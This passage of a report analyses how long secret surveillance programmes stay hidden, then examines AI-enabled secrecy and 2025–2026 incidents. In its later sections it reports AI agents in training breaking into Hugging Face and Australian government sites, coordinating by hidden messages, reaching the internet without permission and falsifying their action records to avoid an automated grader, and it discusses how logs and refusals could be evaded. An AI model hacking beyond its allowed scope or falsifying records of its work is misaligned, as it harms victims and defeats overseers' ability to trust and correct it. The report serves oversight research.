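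Several governments could have exposed the operation but chose to benefit from it. Miller lists Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain as countries that knew of it or received intelligence from it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates and comments on a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence overseers. It adds that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had worked together since 1976, partly to break diplomatic codes, and shared details of the weakened machines. Counting the United States, the intelligence services of at least nine countries knew at least part of the secret. China and the Soviet Union suspected the company and never bought from it, but they did not expose it either.

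Swiss intelligence learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and used the knowledge to read other countries' messages. It told only its director and at most two other employees. When the Swiss federal police investigated the company's ownership in 1994 and 1995, the service didn't share what it knew, and the police gave up without finding out who the owners were. The overseers heard repeatedly about the police inquiry, but nobody told them that foreign agencies owned the company. The defence minister found out on 19 August 2019, about 26 years after the service did, and the rest of the cabinet found out that November, when journalists were already working on the story.

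### Britain's bulk communications data

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 allowed a minister to give phone and internet companies directions in the interests of national security. According to Data Protector (2015), a blog on privacy law, the minister had to show each direction to Parliament unless he thought disclosure would harm national security or foreign relations. The section did not mention collecting data about the whole population.

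GCHQ obtained its first direction for bulk data in 1998 and got others regularly from 2001. MI5 followed in 2005. Under these directions, companies sent the agencies continuous feeds of metadata. The dates come from *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the agencies. The ruling also gives GCHQ's estimate that about 5 per cent of its original intelligence reports relied at least partly on the data.

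Ministers had good opportunities to tell Parliament about MI5's phone data programme in 2000, when Parliament passed a new surveillance law, and in 2003, when it amended the wording of Section 94 itself. BBC News' *How and why MI5 kept phone data spy programme secret* reports that few people knew of the programme even inside MI5's headquarters. Officials thought it valuable against terrorists but realised, particularly after the Snowden leaks, that the public might find it too intrusive. In a 2010 internal policy, MI5 rated its bulk holdings of financial data, a separate collection, a "HIGH corporate risk" because the public did not expect the service to have them.

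By 2015 some outsiders were close to uncovering the practice. In July the interception commissioner, who oversaw the agencies' requests for communications data, wrote a few pages about Section 94 in a public report. In September the campaign group Privacy International added the section to an existing lawsuit. On 4 November Theresa May, the home secretary, admitted the practice while presenting a new surveillance bill. Hansard (2015), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that she gave it little emphasis. She said the bill would replace an existing power under which "successive Governments" had approved access to the data, and that the data had helped MI5 stop a plot against the London Stock Exchange in 2010. Andy Burnham, who replied for the opposition, did not mention Section 94.

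David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, had known about the practice for more than a year. Statewatch's *UK: Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* reprints his explanation that Parliament's intelligence committee had also known, but neither he nor the committee had permission to reveal it. He had recommended that the government admit to its intrusive powers as far as national security allowed, so his review probably helped bring about the admission.

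In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy until November 2015, because the public could not have foreseen it and oversight had been inadequate. It found the arrangements after that date broadly lawful. The admission therefore helped considerably to make the collection legal, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy had served the agencies well. It came 17 years after GCHQ's first direction and ten years after MI5's.

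### Why the true lags are longer

Suppose ten programmes begin in 2016, and the first stays secret for 2 years, the second for 4, and so on up to 20. By 2026 outsiders know of five, which stayed secret for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, an average of 6. The average for all ten is 11 years, but nobody can calculate it until the last programme comes to light in 2036. This bias is called truncation, and dating the five known programmes more carefully would not remove it.

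Truncation can also make it seem that secrets are lasting less time. If ten programmes with the same lags had begun in 1976, outsiders would have known about all of them by 1996. A comparison in 2026 would give a mean lag of 11 years for the older programmes and 6 for the newer ones known so far, although both groups have the same lags.

The real record shows the same pattern, with a median lag of 20 years for the eight programmes that began by 1970 and six years for the 15 that began in 1998 or later. A programme from 1966 has had 60 years to come to light, but one from 2011 has had only 15, so its lag cannot yet be longer than that.

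A fairer test is the share of programmes that came out within 15 years of starting. Three of the eight older programmes did, compared with ten of the twelve newer ones that began by 2011 and so have had about 15 years. But the twelve include only programmes that outsiders now know about, so this large improvement may not be real. If another 15 from the same period are still secret, the share falls to ten in 27, about the same as three in eight. Fifteen is not an implausible number for all the world's intelligence services over 14 years. Some programmes from before 1970 may also still be secret, in which case more than 15 newer ones would have to be secret to cancel the improvement.

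Part of the drop in how long secrets lasted is probably real. Ten of the 15 newer cases are hacking campaigns or tools, which leave traces on victims' machines, and none of the older ones are. Copying files has also become much easier. The burglars of 1971 had to carry paper out of an FBI office, while Schulte could copy at least 180 gigabytes. But the five surveillance programmes begun since 1998 are weak evidence of a trend. The NSA ran four, and the fifth, Britain's, stayed secret for 17 years.

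Late discoveries also lengthen the known lags, as they did for Stuxnet. Corrections nearly always lengthen the estimate, because investigators can find an older sample but rarely have a reason to discard the oldest one they have.

### Signs of programmes that never surfaced

No programme in the table began between 1971 and 1997, partly because the table includes only programmes with a usable starting date. Zircon, a British spy satellite project, is missing for this reason. The Register's *Global spy system ECHELON confirmed at last* (2015), by Duncan Campbell, recalls that police searched his home and office in 1987 over a BBC programme revealing that GCHQ had avoided legislators' scrutiny to get authority for the satellite. Even so, the intelligence services probably started more programmes worth exposing in the last two decades of the Cold War than these cases suggest.

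The Crypto AG investigation also turned up operations that nobody has fully explained. Former officials told Miller that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company after 1993 and supported a third, but the histories he read contain no details of either. They also contain little about what the CIA did with Crypto itself in the 25 years after the Germans left.

Between 2002 and 2008 the Swiss defence ministry found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. The ministry fixed the problem quietly. In November 2020, at least 12 years after the discovery, SRF identified the firm as Omnisec, which had closed two years before. The public learned of the case only because journalists were already looking into Crypto.

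Some evidence no longer exists or is out of reach. In the early 1980s, a CIA officer went through Hagelin's office files and sent the incriminating ones to CIA headquarters. The Swiss service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014, against its own rules. The NSA's early watch list reports were also unavailable to the Church Committee. Even an inquiry with full legal powers could fail to find a programme whose files are gone.

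### Why so many of the cases are American

In 17 of the 23 cases, the United States was responsible or researchers and officials have linked it to the operation. Three of those cases also involved partners. The evidence points to Britain in two cases and China in one, and nobody has firmly established who was behind the other three. The very large size of US intelligence agencies does not explain why the United States accounts for so many of the cases.

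The more important reason is that secrets can come out in more ways in the United States. Reporters can sue for records, as Stern did. Congress has published secrets over a president's objection, and the constitution makes it very hard for the government to stop a newspaper from publishing. Britain is a democracy too, but the Guardian published its first Snowden stories from New York because it had less protection at home. British officials who wanted to reveal Section 94 had no safe way to do so, and the government chose when to disclose it.

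Closed states have few of these outlets. The table's only Chinese case, APT1, came to light because the hackers attacked foreign companies that could hire Mandiant. A longer list would include many more Chinese and Russian hacking campaigns, which American security companies have described in detail, but much less about how those governments monitor messages at home. Foreign security companies have no access to the exchanges, and an employee who leaked the files would risk far more than Drake or even Snowden did.

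The bias probably makes the median too low for governments in general, since the countries with the most outlets for disclosure supply most of the cases, but it is hard to say by how much. Even in Switzerland, which has a free press and an elected parliament, the intelligence service hid what it knew about Crypto AG from the country's ministers for 26 years. The table has no cases of domestic surveillance by closed states, so it can't show how long a closed state in a frontier AI club could hide misuse at home.

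## Does the number of people who know decide how long a secret lasts?

A secret is more likely to get out when more people know it, but the number doesn't reliably predict how long it will last. The US Army's surveillance of protesters involved more than 1,500 operatives and came out after about four years. Swiss intelligence told at most three people that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG, and the country's ministers did not find out for 26 years. But the intelligence services of at least nine countries knew part of the same secret, and it took 25 years to reach a newspaper.

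### Grimes's model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is a much-quoted attempt to forecast how long a secret will last from the number of people who know it. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that everyone in the secret tries to keep it, that each person has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in any year, and that one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it. He left out discovery by outsiders.

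One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so N people all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as a steady yearly rate, which makes the probability of exposure by year t:

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

As long as the yearly chance is small, the result depends almost entirely on p × N × t, so doubling the number of people has about the same effect as doubling the number of years.

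To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each one did.

| Case | People | Years to exposure | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis so it could observe the disease. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors knew penicillin would cure it, to 1972, when Peter Buxtun exposed the study. In the FBI case, the bureau's laboratory gave courts unsound forensic evidence. Grimes counted from 1992, when an employee, Frederic Whitehurst, was warning his superiors about it.

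Grimes wanted to assume that people keep secrets well, so he used his lowest estimate of p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. That estimate came from PRISM. For the same reason, he counted the NSA's entire staff, although he knew that far fewer people would have been aware of the programme.

The next table applies his formula to groups of different sizes, using his lowest and highest values of p.

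| People in the secret | Chance of exposure within 25 years, lowest p | Years until exposure is as likely as not, lowest p | Chance of exposure within 25 years, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 1,700 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 170 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 17 | over 99% |
| 30,000 | 94% | 6 | over 99% |

(Rounding p to four in a million gives 9.5 per cent for 1,000 people.)

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". He based this on a strict standard, a chance of exposure no higher than 5 per cent. At the lowest p, that standard limits a conspiracy to 1,257 people for ten years or 502 for 25, but his formula still gives 1,000 people a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret for 25 years. At the highest p, his claim is right, and even 100 people would struggle to keep a secret. The highest p is 60 times the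 lowest, so the three cases can't settle whether 1,000 people can keep a secret.

The formula also has a flaw that matters only for very large groups. A probability can't be higher than one, so using the yearly probability as a rate limits the rate to one leak a year. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95 per cent under the formula. In 2016 Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years before the chance reached that level. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to the pandemic and gave a figure of 45 weeks for about 887,000 such employees. Most of the difference came from his switch from years to weeks.

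### The error and the correction

Readers found a more basic mistake within three days of publication. Grimes had also modelled secrets about a single past event, where the number of insiders falls as they die. For 5,000 people, his curve showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falling. One reader, nmrqip (2016), objected in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the curve was supposed to show the chance that the secret had already come out, which can't fall because exposure can't be undone.

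Grimes accepted the point the same morning. In March he published a new formula, which adds up the risk year by year as the group shrinks (Grimes (2016), in *Correction*). The new curves never fall, but they rise more slowly as insiders die. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size, including the figures above, and he kept his conclusions. Assuming a constant size also suits most of the programmes in this report better, because a running programme replaces the people who leave.

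Other readers doubted that much of value remained. Martin Robbins argued in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general p from three cases when one differed so much from the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had openly discussed their limits. Robbins's objection matters more than the mathematical error, because even a correct formula requires a reliable p.

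### Hagen's critique

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) first objects that Grimes used only exposed cases, which truncates the sample by leaving out conspiracies that stayed secret. Grimes had accepted that this might make p too high, but thought his other choices more than made up for it, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so it can't show how many small conspiracies stayed secret.

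Hagen's second objection is that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its members know a secret. For the moon landings, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough for a hoax.

Counting staff who don't know a secret can bias the forecast in either direction. If only 3,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, p was about ten times higher than Grimes thought, and a secret known to 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within 25 years. But the result depends on p multiplied by N, so overcounting by the same factor in both the known case and the suspected one would roughly cancel out. The forecast goes wrong when the share of staff who know differs between the two cases, and outsiders cannot know that share for a suspected secret.

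STELLARWIND allows a partial check of Grimes's p because the NSA counted the people it had cleared for the programme, 3,033 by January 2007. With his p, a group of that size had only about a 5 per cent chance of exposure by December 2005, when the New York Times published its article. Applying his method to this case gives a p of about 60 in a million, nearly 15 times his figure. But this is another exposed case, and the count leaves out some of the people who leaked information about the programme, including Snowden and Thomas Tamm, one of the newspaper's sources.

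Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to end a secret. Researchers described the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was running. A group that included Bill Jenkins, who worked for the Public Health Service, sent an editorial condemning it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and nothing happened. Mark Klein, Thomas Drake and William Binney had also spoken about NSA surveillance before Snowden, and Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he had proof.

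Grimes can partly answer this. He calculated p from how long each secret took to come out, so p already measures only successful leaks, not the ones people ignored. But p then depends on how good the leaker's evidence is and how willing editors are to print it, as well as on whether insiders keep quiet, and these vary a great deal from one secret to another.

Hagen's last objection is that the Tuskegee study deceived its subjects from the start, in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p to 2.6 in a million, and the chance that a secret kept by 1,000 people is exposed within 25 years to about 6 per cent. Hagen says this case alone proves Grimes wrong, because it shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for four decades. One such case does not prove that, because Grimes's original p already gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance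 of keeping a secret that long. Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a larger group is more likely to be exposed.

### Do people leak independently?

The model treats insiders' decisions as independent, but the same events affect many insiders at once. Risen's first source and Tamm both approached reporters in the months after the Justice Department's dispute over STELLARWIND in March 2004. The dispute may have prompted one or both of them. Drake's prosecution could have discouraged everyone at the NSA who was thinking of complaining.

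If half of all programmes had staff who never leak, and each person's p in the other half were twice Grimes's figure, the average p would be unchanged. For 30,000 people, though, the chance of exposure within 25 years would fall from 94 per cent to about 50, because the programmes whose staff never leak would stay secret. For 1,000 people, it would fall only from 9.7 per cent to 9.2. The independence assumption therefore makes the model most overconfident about large groups, for which Grimes made his boldest claims.

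### Why secrets might be getting shorter

Grimes considered only insiders and assumed that p stayed the same over time. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that new technology and new ways of spying were making secrets harder to keep. Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, had served on a panel that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden's leak. American agencies must normally declassify documents after 25 years, but Swire asked what would follow if important secrets often came out within months or a few years.

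He gives three reasons in a preview of the paper, Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*:

- The internet lets people publish files without a newspaper, and lets outsiders combine small clues. Amateur astronomers around the world, for example, track spy satellites.
- Agencies depend on technical staff and contractors who may have little loyalty to them. An executive at a large Silicon Valley company told Swire that over 90 per cent of its employees would call Snowden a whistleblower. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies did.
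- Spying now more often means breaking into systems, which the owners may detect, and the communications are spread over many more companies. Instagram had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

In Grimes's model, less loyal staff would raise p and more companies would raise N. The model leaves out the added risk of detection by outsiders.

Swire's evidence that secrets are lasting less time is weak, though his reasoning is plausible. His main example is the 2015 theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US government. The theft shows that governments struggle to protect data, but not that their secret programmes come to light sooner. The executive's figure was a guess about colleagues. Britain's bulk collection of communications data began in 1998, well into the period Swire describes, yet it stayed secret for 17 years.

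Digital storage probably matters most because it helps leakers prove their claims. Snowden could hand over the documents themselves, whereas Tamm could describe only part of what was happening. If proof determines whether a leak exposes a programme or is ignored, easy copying makes exposure more likely even when no more people are willing to talk.

### How compartmentation makes them longer

Compartmentation reduces the number of people who understand a programme and limits what each of them can prove. SHAMROCK, which had a single manager for 18 years, lasted three decades. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the link between the military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up operations so that any one leak would do limited damage. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that NSA staff could process data without knowing that the agency had obtained it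 illegally.

Grimes rejected the compartmentation argument in 2021, but only for medical and scientific plots. He reasoned that independent scientists check one another's results, so a small group could not keep a false finding from being exposed. That is reasonable for a claim about vaccines, but it doesn't apply to an intelligence agency, because no outside scientist can repeat the NSA's searches.

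Computer networks also weaken compartments because they need administrators, as Snowden's discovery of the STELLARWIND draft showed. An agency can keep its analysts in separate compartments and still give one administrator access to every compartment. A useful count would therefore include the people who can reach the files as well as those officially told the secret.

### When AI systems do the work

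Replacing staff with AI could reduce both groups. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, carry it out half-heartedly or tell an outsider. AI systems that obey one leader would remove this check. The report is mainly about seizing power, and about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as hacking and weapons design. It also mentions surveillance and the targeting of political opponents, and the same reasoning applies to any secret programme that needs many staff.

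Grimes's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If AI cut the number of people in a programme from 3,000 to 100, the chance of exposure within 25 years would fall from 26 per cent to 1 per cent at his lowest value of p, and from near certainty to 45 per cent at his highest.

Forethought expects the number of people who know to shrink inside AI developers as well. Many researchers currently need access to the most powerful models to do their jobs. Once AI can do that research, a few executives or officials could keep the best systems to themselves. They might also hide how capable those systems were, since in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise warns that a company could accumulate power undetected by using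 its best systems only internally.

The counter-argument is that AI creates new ways to expose a secret programme. A developer can record every instruction given to a model, and auditors can search those records. The model can also refuse instructions. Forethought recommends all three safeguards, and wants reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions because each request may seem innocent by itself. Stix and colleagues propose rules on who may use internal systems, two bodies inside each company to supervise their use, and information-sharing with cleared staff and government agencies.

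Logs could be better evidence than most of what came out about earlier programmes, because they could show who gave an order, against whom and for what stated purpose. Stolen hacking tools almost never reveal this. Anyone who copied the logs could give a journalist the proof that Tamm lacked.

But a log exposes misuse only if somebody reads it. The NSA ran its alert list in breach of the surveillance court's rules for more than two and a half years before anyone outside the agency noticed. Whoever controls the system may also be able to turn off the logging or delete the records. Forethought itself expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access, and that heads of state could do so on grounds of national security.

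A model's refusal is an even weaker safeguard against secrecy. It may stop the work, but outsiders learn nothing unless a person sees the refusal and reports it. The leader could also switch to a version of the model without the restrictions. A law-abiding model would also need to know what the law is. Bush had authorised STELLARWIND and government lawyers had written opinions supporting it, so such a model might well have complied. Forethought recognises this difficulty and has no full solution.

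Copies of one model are also much less independent than people. If a thousand analysts receive an order, each will judge it by their own conscience, and one of them may object. Copies of the same model, given the same instructions, will probably all respond in much the same way. If the developer has trained the model to comply, or has given it a hidden loyalty to one person, running more copies barely raises the chance that one will object.

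The independent auditors that Forethought recommends are more promising, because they would again involve people whom the leader does not employ. A government that runs its models on a private company's computers also needs some of that company's staff, much as SHAMROCK needed the telegraph companies. The auditors and staff could expose misuse only if they could see how the government used the model and were free to describe it. Senator Wyden knew about the collection of call records but was not free to describe it.

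## How did AI intrusions and state uses of AI come to light in 2025 and 2026?

In 2026 at least four AI developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during training or tests. The public learned of the best-documented cases between five days and about four months after they happened. Most of the evidence was in the developers' logs, so outsiders depended on the companies to look for it and disclose it. Fewer cases of deliberate state use of AI have come to light, and a supplier or the press revealed those.

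### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and it reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It determined that the attack was carried out by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do long tasks by themselves. It did not know who was running them or which model they used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anyone could download.

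The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so neither suggestion was right. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, so Hugging Face had no way to recognise it.

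OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July, so Hugging Face told the public about it within five days of its start. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's security software detected odd activity inside the company's research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those keys. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source without help. The two companies compared records and identified it in a day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed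 the break-in to the public on 21 July, ten days after it began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In May, agents in training started leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

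So for about eight weeks, some OpenAI staff had seen part of the activity, but nobody had connected the parts. Similarly, the NSA staff who ran the alert list for phone records didn't realise that it broke the court's rules. The OpenAI staff had no reason to hide anything from their colleagues, yet the records were not enough to expose the activity until a victim complained in public.

### Who could check OpenAI's account?

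OpenAI asked two outside groups to study what the agents had done. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two people, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent one, all for six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

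The investigators worked almost entirely from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, all provided by OpenAI. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as 7 to 13 July, but METR says the agreed period began on 26 June and that nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigators could not look into the warnings in May. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also outside their remit.

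OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. These disclosures make the findings easier to trust, but they also show how weak METR's position was. It had to be invited to investigate, unlike the Church Committee, which could question officials under oath.

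An AI's activity log is good evidence of misuse only if the AI can't edit it, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of what they had done. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale, but the agents had worked hard at it because they believed that an automated marker would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

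OpenAI and METR drew different conclusions about why OpenAI's models broke in. OpenAI said in July that they did it to get the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they did it mainly to find out how the test was marked. OpenAI had METR's findings while writing part of its technical report, but the report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Readers can compare these accounts with the extracts METR published, but OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and holds the rest.

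METR has since called for routine independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people and whether their training had rewarded similar behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and investigators would need deep access to the developer's systems.

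### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face case led OpenAI to search the records of its past training and tests. In August it found an earlier intrusion, in which an agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been researching medical spending, and it retrieved files that were not meant for the public.

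Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. It is based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

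Nobody at the agency noticed the e-mail until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed on 15 September that its site had a security flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived. (The discovery date varies between accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* (2026) gives both mid-August and July, but the tabled documents and the company's own evidence point to August.)

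Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. The delay divides into three parts:

- for up to 54 days, nobody is known to have been aware of the intrusion;
- for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not;
- for 14 days, the government had OpenAI's e-mail and the public had not been told.

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way. The criticism is fair, but his own government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. The tabled messages show that its staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. This gave them a reason to hurry, much as Risen's forthcoming book did for the editors of the New York Times in 2005.

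Services Australia did not itself detect the intrusion, although its security centre operates day and night. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was sorry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he accepted the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail.

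The two victims' experiences differed partly because one intrusion was much larger. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took thousands of actions and gained control of servers. In the Medicare case, a single agent read some files on a public website, which is much easier to miss among ordinary visits. An intelligence agency seeking one person's records would want its intrusion to look more like the Medicare case.

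OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Australia is checking this with help from its signals intelligence agency, but the first account of what the agent took came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI later added other Australian services to the list, including a crime-mapping tool and a bush fire database in New South Wales, and a health reporting system in Victoria. TechRadar reports that the company found no access to individual medical or criminal records in the crime-mapping and Victorian cases.

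More cases may emerge from OpenAI's review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and goes back to November 2025. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations, most of which have not been publicly identified. These cases may stay secret if the victims prefer to keep quiet, as F-Secure's customers did about Regin. Kwon said OpenAI would support a law requiring developers to report breaches, and that it had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

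### The other developers

Google was at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, an article on the Russian-language news site The Insider. Much less is public about the Google, Anthropic and Meta cases than about OpenAI's.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set the tests up wrongly. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest break-in and nine days after OpenAI's first statement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its records or to publish what it already knew, but the dates alone can't show which.

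Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May. The Indian Express reported that Google confirmed this in September, after a press report. The public therefore learned of the intrusions about four months after they happened, and from a journalist before Google. Google may have planned to announce them anyway, but if its staff noticed them at the time, they had all summer to do so.

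### A supplier that watched its customer

Anthropic began to uncover the clearest public case of a state using a frontier model for spying in September 2025, when it noticed suspicious activity on Claude accounts. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and told the organisations affected. On 13 November it published a report on the campaign, which it called GTG-1002. The hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

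The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first noticed it. It came to light through provider monitoring, in which the company that supplies a tool sees what its customer is doing with it. Suppliers played a different part in most of the older cases. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK never asked what the NSA did with their customers' messages, and intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG. WhatsApp came closest to Anthropic's role when it warned users about Paragon's spyware, but it had not sold the attackers anything.

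A supplier's logs can show the target and purpose of an operation, which malware rarely does. They can also record failed attempts, which the intended victims may never notice.

Only Anthropic had the logs in the GTG-1002 case. Several security researchers complained that its report contained no technical details they could use to check the claims or search their own networks. Mandiant had published far more about Unit 61398 in 2013. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which made its models look powerful and its staff look alert. But a company has little to gain from inventing a case in which foreign spies used its product successfully. The campaign very probably took place, but the attribution to China depends on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

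Suppliers can reveal such uses only if the model runs on their computers and they are willing to speak. A user can easily avoid the first condition by running a model itself, as Hugging Face did to analyse its intruder's log. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and noted as an advantage that none of the data left the company. A spy agency can do the same, in which case no supplier will have a record of the use.

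The second condition is also harder to meet than the GTG-1002 case suggests. In that case, an American company exposed a Chinese operation, which fits the national pattern in security companies' reports. The company had no contract in Beijing to lose and could count on Washington's approval.

### Claude and the US defence department

A dispute in early 2026 involved an AI company that supplied its own government. The public had known since November 2024 that Anthropic was offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. It did not know what the agencies were using the model for.

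On 13 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and did not establish what the model had contributed. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had played any part. The report came about six weeks after the raid, most likely because an insider talked to a journalist.

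By then the company and the department were arguing over their contract. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but would not let a supplier set the terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

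Outsiders learned much from the quarrel about what each side wanted to be allowed to do, but almost nothing about what the department had done. The quarrel produced no evidence that anyone had used Claude for mass surveillance. The public had been in much the same position with ECHELON.

The dispute also became public only because Anthropic was willing to lose the business. A supplier that accepts any lawful use has no such dispute with its customer, and its staff may have no right to see what happens on a classified network. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order.

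### How far the short lags can be trusted

The table lists the cases in the order they happened. The lag runs from the event to the day the public learned of it. For GTG-1002, it runs from the day Anthropic noticed the campaign, which may have started earlier.

| Case | Event | First noticed by | Developer knew | Public knew | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | by mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | about 2 months |
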